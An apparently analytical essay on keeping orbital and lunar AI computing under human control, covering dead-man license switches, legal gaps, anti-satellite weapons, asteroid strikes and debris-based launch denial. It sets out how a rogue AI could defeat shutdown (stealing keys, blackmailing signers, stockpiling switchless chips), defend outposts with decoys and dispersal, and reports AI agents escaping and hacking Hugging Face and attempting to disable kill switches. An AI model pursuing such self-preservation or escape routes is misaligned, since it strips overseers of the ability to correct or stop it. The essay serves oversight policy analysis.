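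## Remote shutdown, and owners who refuse to use it

The owner of an orbital data center can turn it off from Earth with one command, as long as its equipment responds. Owners control their satellites through radio links, ground stations and software keys, and by deciding whether to send propellant and replacements. These controls fail in different ways if the AI on board stops cooperating.

### Controlling a satellite without touching it

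Operators send a satellite coded radio messages. Its receiver checks that each message is genuine, and its flight computer carries out the order. None of this has to involve the AI. In a cautious design, the AI would run on its own chips, and the flight computer, a much simpler machine, could cut their power. Many satellites also have a decoder that executes a few vital commands, such as a restart, without using the flight software. An AI that broke into the flight computer would still be subject to those commands.

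This separation disappears if the owner lets the AI fly the satellite. That would be a natural step, since Starlink satellites already dodge debris without waiting for instructions. A large fleet is also harder to retake than a single satellite. Peter Beling, interviewed in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *The AI Race Is Moving to Space*, points out that a network of a million satellites could route traffic around any that failed or fell to a cyberattack. He meant this as an advantage for the owners, but if a rogue AI held the fleet, it would still have the remaining satellites after the owners retook some of them.

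A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so operators need many stations, or lasers that relay commands between satellites. An uncooperative AI could refuse to relay the commands. If governments closed the stations, the AI would lose its customers and much of its influence on Earth, but its solar panels would keep working. Forethought considers ground equipment the weak point in the security of orbital data centers, and cites a 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat that disabled thousands of modems across Europe. A rogue AI could use similar weaknesses to lock out the operators. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends that operators disclose which ground stations they depend on. Governments would then know where to act in an emergency, but attackers would also know which stations to target.

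The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* already requires satellites to have a device that is certain to stop their radio transmissions, such as a timer, a limited-life battery or a command from the ground. The rule exists to prevent interference. A satellite that stopped transmitting by radio could still compute and communicate with nearby satellites by laser.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that stops an AI agent by blocking its credentials, the secret keys that prove it is allowed to do its work. In orbit, this would cut the AI off from outside accounts and data without stopping its chips. Owners could also encrypt the AI's weights and keep the decryption key on Earth. The AI would then need their help after every restart, unless it had saved an unencrypted copy while it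 was running.

Withholding supplies works whether or not the AI cooperates, but it is slow. Government approvals currently limit Starship to 145 launches a year, according to Forethought, so the United States can already legally restrict the supply of new satellites. But even if it stopped every launch, most of the chips in orbit would probably keep working for several years.

### Leicht's argument

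Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in 2026 that governments should not allow large amounts of computing into orbit without a reliable way to turn it off. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Governments can physically stop a data center on Earth. They can send in troops or cut the power.
2. If launch costs keep falling and engineers solve the remaining problems, much of the computing built in the 2030s will go into orbit.
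3. Nobody can enter or unplug a data center in orbit. Closing its ground stations would hurt the owner, but the AI agents on board would keep running, and the owner might have a backup site.
4. The law still applies to the satellites and to the company, but a legal order works only if somebody obeys it.
5. If the company or the AI stops responding, the government can only hope that the company still cares about injunctions, or try to shoot down its own industry's satellites.
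6. Governments therefore need a remote switch, and they need it before the computing in orbit becomes dangerous.

Leicht assumes the second premise for the sake of argument and admits that it may be false. The fourth premise is well supported. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so the models went offline for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Because Anthropic complied, the order would presumably have worked just as well if the chips had been in orbit, but the case doesn't show what would happen if a company refused.

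The fifth premise is too strong. If a company ignored an injunction, a government could arrest its executives, seize its keys, halt its launches or try to break into its satellites by radio before resorting to a missile. But most of these measures work through people, and none would reliably stop an AI that had already locked its owners out. Leicht's conclusion therefore holds better for a rogue AI than for a disobedient company.

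### A switch that needs permission to stay on

An ordinary off switch works only if a message reaches it, and an AI might prevent that. Leicht suggests that the most cautious choice would be a dead man's switch, which halts the chips when an authorizing signal stops. The AI would need that signal to stay on, and only humans could provide it.

The idea of licensing chips in this way is older than the plans for orbit. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid license. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes another proposal, in which a regulator would periodically renew a license stored in a small processor beside the main chip, and a chip could disable itself if anyone tampered with it. In orbit, the switch might work like this:

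1. The manufacturer builds a public key into each chip. The matching private key stays on Earth.
2. Every day, the holders of the private key sign a short renewal and send it to the satellite.
3. A circuit that the AI's software cannot alter uses the public key to check the signature. The AI can read the public key, but it cannot forge a signature with it.
4. If no valid renewal arrives before the license expires, the circuit stops the chip.

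The chip would need to have its own clock or count its calculations, because an AI that controlled the satellite's clock could set it back. Each renewal would also need a new number so that the AI could not reuse an old renewal.

A longer license reduces accidental shutdowns but delays deliberate ones. Suppose 1% of daily renewals fail at random. With one-day licenses, a fleet of a million satellites would have 10,000 accidental shutdowns a day. With three-day licenses, a satellite would stop only after three failures in a row, so the fleet would have about one accidental shutdown a day. But a rogue AI could then keep running for up to three days after humans decided to stop it.

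It is uncertain whether an AI could defeat such a switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable a switch. Those attempts show why the switch should not depend on software the AI can reach, but they are weak evidence that an AI could defeat a circuit inside a chip. It would probably have a better chance of success by finding an error in the circuit's design, stealing the private key, or deceiving or blackmailing the people who sign the renewals. It might also interfere earlier, while humans were relying on AI to help design the chips.

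The switch would also work only on chips that contain it, so an AI that had copied itself to ordinary computers would survive. A rogue AI planning a refuge would stockpile chips without a switch, and if it ever had its own chip plant, even one of 1990s quality, it would leave the switch out. The switch is a promising way to keep a foothold under human command, though Leicht describes the hardware as something engineers still have to develop and perfect.

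### Who would hold the switch

Anyone who could turn off most of the world's computing would be very powerful. Leicht warns that such fine-grained oversight would greatly concentrate power, and he does not want governments to improvise it in a crisis and hand it to an unconstrained president or prime minister. Moving computing to orbit would concentrate power even without a remote shutdown switch. Counties, states and foreign countries now have some influence over the companies that use data centers on their land. If the data centers were in orbit, much of that influence would pass to the federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and to the few places that have launch sites.

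One remedy is to divide the private key. Suppose five institutions each hold a share and any three can sign a renewal. A thief would need three shares, and three institutions would have to refuse before the satellites stopped. If all five had to sign, a thief would need every share, but any one institution could shut down the whole fleet by refusing. The right number of required signers depends on whether people are more afraid of an AI that nobody stops or of somebody who stops it for bad reasons. The 2024 proposal for renewable licenses included a similar idea, that several parties should approve risky AI training before it begins.

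The people who proposed those licenses also warned that a badly built switch could become a target for criminals, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. An enemy would find it difficult to block the renewals by jamming. Forethought reports that when Iran jammed Starlink in 2026, over 80% of data packets were lost before SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas. Even with 80% loss, a station that sent a short renewal 20 times would get at least one copy through about 99% of the time. Destroying the places where the institutions keep their shares would be more effective, since the whole fleet would stop within three days. Backup sites would help, but they would also give thieves more places to steal shares from.

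The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a much stronger claim in its title than this evidence would support. But a switch could make a disaster worse if an AI gained control of it. If defenders relied on their own AI systems in orbit, a rogue AI with the private key could let those systems' licenses expire and renew only its own. Separate keys for separate fleets would reduce that danger.

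### What the law requires

The Outer Space Treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, gives governments three kinds of duty or power over a private satellite:

- The "appropriate" state, which is responsible for what the company does in space, must authorize its activities and supervise them continuously.
- A state that launches a satellite, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is liable for damage the satellite does to other states or their people.
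- The state that registers the satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

For a SpaceX satellite, all of these would normally point to the United States. The answer is less clear if a company from one country launches from a second and asks a third to register its satellite. Leicht expects companies to look for launch sites with favorable terms, and names Norway, New Zealand and Canada among the democracies with suitable coastlines.

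"Control" in the treaty means legal authority. It does not require a state to be able to turn a satellite off, or the satellite's owner to install an off switch. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, Vishal Sharma points out that a court cannot seize a server in orbit and a regulator cannot board one. He wants international law to require tamper-resistant monitoring in the hardware, to prove to regulators that the computer was following the rules. The monitoring would help regulators notice a violation, but they would still need a way to stop it.

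Sharma's point about boarding does not apply on the Moon, at least on paper, because the treaty opens all stations and equipment there to representatives of other member states, provided that access is reciprocal and they give reasonable notice. Inspectors would still have to get there, and a rogue AI would have no reason to let them in. The treaty is less clear about machines built off Earth. The company would still own what its lunar factory made, but the treaty gives jurisdiction over an object "launched into outer space" to the state that registered it, and nobody would have launched a robot built on the Moon.

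American lawmakers have proposed a more direct rule. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

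At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise it will expire and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, since he joins the leadership of a Democratic House that month.

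Even if it passed, the bill would have large gaps. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, but only if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An AI that a faction kept for its own use would be exempt. Incidents during structured testing would also be exempt, and the Hugging Face break-in began during such testing. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is about 0.4% of SpaceX's value when it went public in June 2026, so a very rich owner could treat the fine as an expense. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) adds that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

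### An owner who will not use the switch

One company could own the rockets, the satellites and the AI, and its leaders could decide to ignore the government. Leicht imagines an AI laboratory doing this because it believes it is close to superintelligence. Every shutdown switch would work, but the people who control them would refuse to use them. A switch would help the government only if somebody outside the company could operate it, and a faction that built its own satellites could leave out any switch it did not control.

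The government would still have great power on the ground. Police could arrest the leaders, and courts could freeze their bank accounts and appoint someone else to run the company. Officials could close its factories and launch sites and revoke its licenses. Employees might hand over the keys, either willingly or to avoid prison. If the satellites still accepted those keys, the new managers could shut everything down from an ordinary control room.

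The faction could prepare for this by giving its machines standing orders, which are routine in spaceflight. The two Voyager probes, for example, carry backup instructions for continuing a basic mission if they can no longer receive commands. The faction's orders might be to keep building, to reject the old keys if the leaders miss a weekly message, and to ignore any later order to stop. Simple software could follow such orders for a while, and a capable AI could also adapt them to events its owners had not foreseen.

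Once in custody, even the owners might be unable to call the machines back. An AI instructed to ignore orders given under duress could not be sure whether a recall order was sincere or forced. The owners might want this, because threatening them is pointless if they cannot give in. If a court then gave control of the company to someone else and the AI resisted, the AI would be rogue under the definition used here, although its behavior and goals had not changed.

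Even with standing orders, however, satellites would fail as their chips wore out. A fleet might outlast its owners' arrest by several years, but it would still be a foothold. The danger would be greater if the faction had already landed a factory and a large stock of spare parts on the Moon. The machines could then use those years to become less dependent on Earth, and arresting the owners would no longer stop them.

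### Owners who need Earth

There is a good case that such an owner would never get that far. Leicht acknowledges that American AI companies remain subject to American law, and that whoever controls the launch sites controls the replacements for aging satellites. He also expects the satellites to depend on imports, especially solar panels, whose supply chain China nearly monopolizes. An owner in open revolt would lose suppliers in several countries at once.

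Such an owner would also lose most of its money, because shares in an outlaw company would be nearly worthless, however many satellites it had. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each in June 2026, raising about $75 billion. Tokos complains that companies like SpaceX answer to their investors rather than to ordinary citizens, but investors also provide some restraint, since they would hardly welcome a war with the government that licenses the company's rockets.

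This restraint is strong for a company that wants to stay in business, but it could weaken. Leicht expects AI laboratories to need fewer customers and human researchers as AI takes over more of the work, which would leave fewer people able to object or leave. Governments might also hesitate to punish a company they depend on. Tokos notes that Amazon's and OneWeb's satellite internet services already rely on SpaceX launches, although both compete with SpaceX's Starlink.

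The threat of losing a fortune would also not deter owners who believed their AI was about to give them something worth more than the company. They would need Earth's markets only until then, so they would have good reason to look like an ordinary business while they launched what they needed. While the company was still applying for launch licenses, governments would therefore have to insist on a shutdown switch they could operate themselves.

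## Whether humans could destroy an outpost in orbit, on the Moon or on an asteroid

If a shutdown switch fails, or the people who control it refuse to use it, governments can still try force. Four countries have destroyed satellites in low Earth orbit with missiles, and NASA has crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid 11 million km away. But none of those targets took evasive action or fired back, and no country is known to have a weapon designed to hit targets on the Moon or an asteroid.

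### Missiles in low Earth orbit

An anti-satellite missile can hit a satellite without entering orbit itself. A rocket launches a small guided vehicle into the satellite's path, and the vehicle uses a heat-sensing camera to steer into its target. They collide at several kilometers a second, so the vehicle needs no explosive. The Chinese version reportedly weighs 600 kg and flies on a modified medium-range missile, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). It can probably reach an altitude of 1,000 to 1,500 km, which would cover nearly all the orbits planned for Starmind.

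| Year | Country | Altitude of the target | Debris large enough to track | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | 865 km | 3,536 pieces | probably decades |
| 2008 | United States | about 240 km | 174 pieces | mostly weeks |
| 2019 | India | 282 km | 125 larger pieces | 18 pieces still up after nine months |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | over 1,800 pieces | some still up years later |

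These were easy targets because each country fired at its own satellite, knew its orbit precisely and chose when to fire. The American missile needed only about 170 seconds to reach its target. CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that no country has destroyed another country's satellite.

Hitting a target in low orbit limits the debris but does not keep all of it low. India deliberately picked a low orbit, as Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted. Yet nine of the 18 pieces left after nine months were on paths that rose above 1,000 km, according to Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019). CelesTrak's *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis* found that debris from the American shoot-down reached 2,689 km, more than ten times the altitude of the collision.

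Only four countries have shown they can guide a missile to a satellite, but many more could probably develop such weapons. CSIS counts about 30 countries with ballistic missiles, and nearly 80% of working satellites fly below 800 km, where many of those missiles could reach them. Guiding the missile to its target is harder than reaching that height.

The other limit is the number of weapons. In the 1980s the United States planned 112 anti-satellite missiles for its F-15 fighters but built only 15 and fired five before canceling the program, according to Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). Its current missile-defense interceptors could add to the supply, though the ones it prepared to shoot down a satellite in 2008 needed modified software. These weapons could easily destroy one rogue data center in low orbit, but not a fleet of thousands.

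### Jammers, lasers and other satellites

Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites, but armies at war have so far used only methods that leave satellites intact, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The most common is jamming, which drowns out radio signals. Jamming could cut off an AI in orbit from its customers and accomplices on the ground, but the AI's chips would keep running.

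Lasers might do more. China has several ground-based lasers that can damage satellite sensors, and by the late 2020s it could have ones strong enough to damage a satellite's structure, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Sensor damage could disable even a data center that doesn't photograph the ground, because most satellites work out which way they are pointing from small cameras that track the stars. If a laser ruined those cameras, the satellite might lose its aim at the Sun and run out of power, much as Galaxy 15 did.

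Satellites can also attack other satellites. Russia has put several probable prototypes of such weapons into low orbit since 2017. *Embracing orbital warfare* (Elefteriu, 2026) describes a 2025 simulation by Chinese scientists in which 99 satellites could approach nearly 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours, staying near each for at least ten seconds. At that rate, they could visit 10,000 satellites in less than four days.

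The simulation solved a scheduling problem but did not show that ten seconds would be enough to disable a satellite, or that the attackers would have enough propellant to continue for days. The result also depends on the targets keeping to their predicted orbits, and an AI that noticed the first attacks would have good reason to move the rest of its fleet.

### Nuclear explosions

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. According to *Space Security*, a study of the law on anti-satellite weapons, one aim was to learn whether stronger radiation belts could disable ballistic missiles. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months they crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

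The effect could be much larger today. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, warns that a single explosion might destroy everything in low orbit within a month, and that it might be more than a year before new satellites could survive there. Experimental radio transmitters that clear the trapped particles might shorten the wait to several months. Garretson is arguing for more spending on space industry and describes something close to the worst case, but the 1962 test makes widespread damage credible.

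A nuclear weapon is probably the only existing weapon that could disable thousands of satellites at once. Every satellite in low orbit would fly through the radiation from the explosion, so a large fleet would offer little protection. An AI could shield its chips from most of the electrons with a centimeter or more of metal, but it could not shield its solar panels that way.

A nuclear explosion in orbit that disabled a rogue AI's satellites would also disable everyone else's and endanger the crews of two space stations. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, although governments facing a rogue AI might decide to break it. Until the early 1970s, the United States kept missiles ready on a Pacific island that could carry a 1.4-megaton warhead to satellites as high as 1,300 km. The warhead would probably have destroyed anything within 8 km. According to the U.S. Space Force, Russia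 is now developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon.

### High orbits

Satellites in geostationary orbit are mostly out of range of today's missiles, and their distance would help protect them from a nuclear explosion far below. In 2013, China launched a rocket that climbed to about 30,000 km. Chinese officials called it a scientific experiment, but Secure World Foundation finds the evidence more consistent with a weapon test. The foundation considers Chinese missiles for such altitudes experimental, and no one has hit a target that high.

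Towing is better established. In 2022, China's SJ-21 satellite took hold of a dead navigation satellite and moved it to a disposal orbit above the geostationary ring, showing that a spacecraft can capture another that was not designed to be captured. A satellite that fired its thrusters or spun when another spacecraft approached would be much harder to catch.

### The Moon

People have been crashing spacecraft into the Moon since 1959. In 2009, NASA crashed an empty rocket stage of about 2.3 tonnes into a dark crater near the south pole at 2.5 km/s to look for water. In 2024, the Japanese lander SLIM touched down about 55 meters from its target. Hitting a known building on the Moon would therefore require little new technology, and the flight would take three to five days once a rocket and a payload were ready.

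Equipment buried beneath an outpost would be harder to destroy than the building above it. During the Apollo program, NASA crashed five used rocket stages into the Moon. Each weighed about 14 tonnes, struck at 2.6 km/s and released as much energy as 11 tonnes of TNT. The craters are 30 to 40 meters wide but only a few meters deep. Chips buried 20 meters down would probably survive such an impact, though the outpost would lose any solar panels and radiators nearby.

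A nuclear warhead could reach much deeper. On Earth, a one-megaton explosion at ground level digs a crater about 300 meters wide and 70 meters deep in dry soil, and the Moon's weaker gravity would make a crater there larger. But the Moon has no air to carry a blast wave, so machinery a few kilometers away might survive behind a hill. Nobody has sent a nuclear weapon to the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids putting one there.

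Governments could also try to seize the outpost by landing robots or soldiers to cut its cables. This would spare the equipment and let them check that nothing was still running. An AI with its own robots could resist, and it would know the terrain better. Such an assault is still only an idea. It would be much easier on the Moon than on an asteroid that takes a year to reach.

### What DART showed about asteroids

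The only practical evidence about striking an asteroid to change it comes from DART, a NASA mission to test whether an impact could deflect a dangerous asteroid. On September 26, 2022, the spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kg, hit Dimorphos at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos is about 150 meters across and orbits a larger asteroid. The impact shortened the time each orbit takes by about half an hour.

DART had to steer itself because radio signals from Earth would have taken too long to correct its path at the end. It relied on a single camera for the last four hours and could distinguish Dimorphos from the larger asteroid it orbits only in about the last hour. It still hit within 25 meters of the center. That is accurate enough to hit a small asteroid, and perhaps a particular cluster of buildings on one.

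Preparing the mission took much longer than flying it. NASA approved the preliminary design in June 2017 and launched the spacecraft 53 months later, in November 2021. The flight took another ten months. Astronomers had also known about the target for years and had measured its orbit well.

### A strike on an asteroid base

Suppose telescopes reveal a hostile base on a near-Earth asteroid, and governments want to hit it with a spacecraft like DART. The table uses DART's construction and flight times. The other figures are guesses, and the wait for a launch window could be much longer for an asteroid that rarely comes near Earth.

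| Step | Starting from nothing | Impactor already built and stored |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the threat and decide | 3 months | 1 month |
| Design, build and test | 53 months | none |
| Prepare the rocket | included above | 1 month |
| Wait for a launch window | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fly | 10 months | 10 months |
| Total | 6 years | 1.5 years |

Emergency funding and AI engineers could shorten the 53 months considerably, and a more powerful rocket could shorten the flight. Storing a few impactors in advance would save more time than either, and they would also be useful against natural asteroids. Either way, the base could keep growing until the impactor arrived.

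The energy of the impact is half the mass times the square of the speed:

½ × 580 kg × (6,100 m/s)² ≈ 11 billion joules

This equals about 2.6 tonnes of TNT, less than a quarter of the energy of an Apollo rocket stage. It would dig at most a few meters into firm ground, and machinery under 10 or 20 meters of rock would probably survive.

Many asteroids have loose surfaces, however. In 2019, Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft fired a 2 kg copper projectile at the asteroid Ryugu at 2 km/s. Because the surface is loose rubble and the gravity is extremely weak, the impact made a crater about 14 meters wide and almost 3 meters deep. DART carried about 2,700 times as much energy. If crater size grows with the cube root of energy, DART would dig a crater about 14 times larger on such ground, or about 200 meters wide and 40 meters deep. The actual crater would probably be smaller, because gravity hinders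 large craters more than small ones.

How well burial protects a base depends on the asteroid. On Ryugu, which is about 900 meters across, an AI could bury its machinery 100 meters down, where it would be fairly safe from an impactor of this size. A loose body as small as Dimorphos might be too small to bury the machinery deep enough.

Governments could also send a heavier spacecraft. A 100-tonne ship at DART's speed would hit with the energy of about 450 tonnes of TNT and dig a crater five or six times as deep. A one-megaton nuclear warhead would release almost 400,000 times as much energy as DART, but it would have to explode at the right instant while approaching at several kilometers a second, or slow down first. Engineers have studied using nuclear explosions to deflect asteroids, but no one has tried it.

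### How an outpost could defend itself

An attacker could stop buried chips by hitting the radiators and power supply on the surface, unless the AI repaired these before its chips overheated or its batteries ran out. To keep running after such a strike, a buried outpost would need robots that could rebuild its surface equipment.

An outpost would be much harder to destroy if it were spread across many sites. Suppose it has 20 sites, each able to rebuild the others, and one impactor has an 80% chance of destroying one site. If the attacker sends one impactor to each site, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With two per site it is 44%, and with three it is 85%. DART cost about $325 million, so 60 similar impactors would cost almost $20 billion, although building that many would lower the price of each.

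Decoys would multiply the attacker's bill. If the outpost added 180 dummy sites that looked like the real ones, sending three impactors to every site, real or dummy, would take 600 and cost $195 billion at the same price. Decoys in orbit would be easier to expose. Sunlight pushes a light balloon decoy off course more than it does a heavy satellite, and in low orbit the thin air also slows the balloon more, so an attacker could tell them apart by tracking them for long enough. A balloon would work best if the satellite released it shortly before the attack.

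Both defenses would also use a lot of the AI's resources. Twenty sites that could each rebuild the others would need 20 sets of the machinery that is hardest to make. If only one site had the chip plant, or most of the imported chips, the attacker could concentrate on that one. An outpost that depended on a stockpile could divide it among the sites, but it would then lose a twentieth of its remaining life with each site destroyed.

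Satellites can also move out of a missile's way, and this works far better when the missile has farther to travel. An electric thruster like Starlink's adds roughly 0.0002 m/s to a satellite's speed every second. In the 170 seconds that the American missile took to reach its target in 2008, that would shift the satellite by about 3 meters, too little to save it. A missile might need five hours to reach geostationary orbit, and in that time the thruster could shift the satellite by about 30 km. The missile could correct its course, but only until it ran out of fuel. A base tunneled into an asteroid would have months of warning but no way to move its tunnels out of the missile's path.

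The base could use those months to prepare a defense. At 6 km/s, a pebble carries about four times the energy of its weight in TNT, so a small cloud of gravel in DART's path would have wrecked it. If the base broke up an impactor ten minutes before arrival, when it was 3,700 km away, and the pieces flew apart at 10 m/s, they would spread over several kilometers and most would miss. A laser that blinded the camera might also work, since DART had only one. No spacecraft has defended itself in either way, and an attacker could counter with armor, extra cameras or several impactors at once.

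### Whether attack has the advantage in orbit

Leicht argues that space favors the attacker, because nobody can put an orbital data center in a bunker or hide it. He suggests that if much of the world's computing moves to orbit, governments should build large numbers of anti-satellite weapons on Earth so that any country could stop another from doing something reckless with its AI. The evidence supports him for a single satellite in low orbit. Four countries have shown that they can hit one, mostly within a few attempts.

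The case is much weaker for a large fleet. If each interceptor costs $10 million and never misses, destroying 10,000 satellites would cost $100 billion, and destroying the million planned for Starmind $10 trillion. Mass-produced satellites might be cheaper than the missiles. Leicht partly accepts this objection because he worries that a country with enough rockets could launch satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons against them. Weapons that each disable many satellites, like those in the Chinese simulation, might restore the attacker's advantage if they worked.

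Destroying satellites would also create debris. More than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimeter are already in orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. If every hit produced 1,500 trackable pieces, about the initial count from Russia's hit, destroying 1,000 satellites would produce 1.5 million, some 30 times the number of trackable objects in low orbit today. The attacker's own satellites would have to fly through this debris. Unrelated services, including weather forecasting and disaster response, could suffer for years, according to a Lowy Institute commentary.

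Leicht thinks this could make the threat a good deterrent, because debris does the most harm to whoever has the most satellites. The threat might restrain a company or a country, and perhaps an AI whose only computers were in low orbit, but it would not restrain an AI that had moved its essential machinery to the Moon. Humans would then have more to lose than the AI from a ruined low orbit, and the AI might even welcome it.

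Industry beyond low orbit could also replace what is destroyed in low orbit. Garretson recommends that the United States build such an industry so that it could replace its satellites "from above" after a nuclear attack. An enemy would then have to destroy factories both on Earth and in space, and an early attack on those in space would reveal its intentions. The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI with a lunar factory. Garretson cites a design for an electromagnetic catapult that could launch a tonne of material off the Moon every two hours, or 4,380 tonnes a year, but it has not been built.

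### Whether debris could keep rockets on the ground

An AI that had already left might use debris deliberately, to stop humans from sending weapons after it. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, examines a similar plan: some group establishes self-sustaining machinery beyond the Earth and then fills low orbit with debris so that no one can follow. The study estimates a rocket's risk with a simple formula:

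expected fatal hits = fragments per cubic meter × cross-section of the rocket × relative speed × time among the debris

The risk of debris destroying a rocket during launch is currently tiny. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square meters that takes 500 seconds to climb through the debris would suffer a fatal hit about once in two million launches. Satellites face a much greater risk because they stay in orbit for years.

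The danger rises steeply as debris accumulates. If hits occur at random and a rocket would suffer E of them on average, its chance of suffering none is e⁻ᴱ. For large E, the number of launches that gives an even chance of at least one success is about

0.69 × eᴱ

| Expected fatal hits per rocket | Chance that one rocket gets through | Launches for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 1 |
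| 1 | 37% | 2 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 760 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 2.3 million |

Roughly doubling the debris raises the expected hits from 7 to 15 and multiplies the number of launches needed by 3,000, so humans could not overcome a dense cloud just by sending more rockets.

Forethought estimates that 10 hits per rocket would require about 6,000 tonnes of millimeter-sized grains, or 40 Starship flights. A mistake in converting kilograms to tonnes makes this figure ten times too low. A second error makes it four times too high, because the calculation uses the rocket's own speed of 2 km/s instead of the roughly 8 km/s at which the grains would cross its path. Correcting both gives about 15,000 tonnes, or 100 flights, which a large launch company could still manage.

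These numbers hold only if every grain is the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Forethought expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times larger, and gives several other reasons to think the threat is smaller than it first appears.

Shielding is the most important defense. A thin sheet of metal in front of a rocket's wall shatters an incoming grain, so the wall only has to stop small particles spread over a wider area. The International Space Station has such shields. Forethought estimates that with a 20 cm gap between the sheet and the wall, a wall less than a centimeter thick would stop a one-centimeter fragment at 10 km/s. Protecting a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would take about 10 tonnes of extra metal, or less if its tank walls served as part of the shield. If shields stopped 99% of the grains, the expected number getting through would fall from 100 to one.

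The attacker would struggle to get around this by changing the size of the grains. Millimeter grains give the most hits per tonne, but by the study's formula a quarter of a millimeter of aluminum behind the outer sheet would stop them. One-centimeter pieces are much harder to stop, but each weighs 1,000 times as much, so the same number of hits would take 1,000 times the mass. Forethought admits that some material might pierce the outer sheet without shattering, and the armor would then need to be far heavier.

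The plan would also be hard to carry out. Launch companies check what they carry, and a hundred flights full of sand would attract attention long before the last one. Other countries could then bomb the launch sites or use the remaining time to send up their own spacecraft. The grains would have to be spread around the whole planet, since there is no single route to space to block. Air would drag the smallest ones down from 500 km within days to months, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

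An AI on the Moon would be safer from interference, and throwing a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a tenth of the energy needed to put one into low orbit from the Earth. But rock thrown toward the Earth would swing past it and back out again, or burn up. It would have to slow down to settle in low orbit, and loose sand cannot steer. Slowing down by repeatedly grazing the atmosphere might take three to six months, during which people on Earth could respond. The AI would first have to build spacecraft with engines to deliver the debris.

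Debris from shooting down satellites would not stop humans from reaching space either. In Forethought's pessimistic estimate, after a runaway chain of collisions with 50 times the expected mass in orbit, a rocket would suffer an average of 0.25 fatal hits, so about 28% more launches would make up for the losses. Low orbit would become very dangerous for satellites, but humans could still send weapons to the Moon.

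Small missiles would get through even more easily. A missile with a cross-section of one square meter would take a hundredth as many hits as the rocket in the formula, so a cloud that caused an average of 10 fatal hits per rocket would cause only 0.1 per missile. The same cloud would hit an unprotected satellite more than a dozen times a day. An AI that used this defense would lose its own satellites in low orbit and still not be safe there from missiles.

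Forethought did not study other ways to stop launches, and thinks some could be far more effective. An AI might sabotage launch sites or arm its satellites to shoot at rockets as they climb, when they are large, fragile and easy to see. But armed satellites cannot hover over a launch site. If 1,000 of them were spread evenly around the Earth, only about six would be within 1,000 km of any given site at one time. Humans could launch many rockets together and face only those six at first, though others would arrive within minutes.

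## Hiding on Earth compared with leaving it

An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could stay on Earth and run copies of itself on rented or stolen computers, or set up a hidden base with its own machines. Both would be much cheaper than an outpost on the Moon. Neither would be a refuge at first, because the AI would depend on a society that would stop it if people found it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

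### What a hidden AI would still need

An AI running on someone else's computers on Earth needs people to generate the power, cool the building and replace broken chips. Technicians would do this work without knowing they were helping it, whereas nobody can yet replace a failed chip in orbit. But the AI would have to keep paying for computing time or stealing it. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the 16 chips that would comfortably hold one copy of a strong model cost about $420,000 a year.

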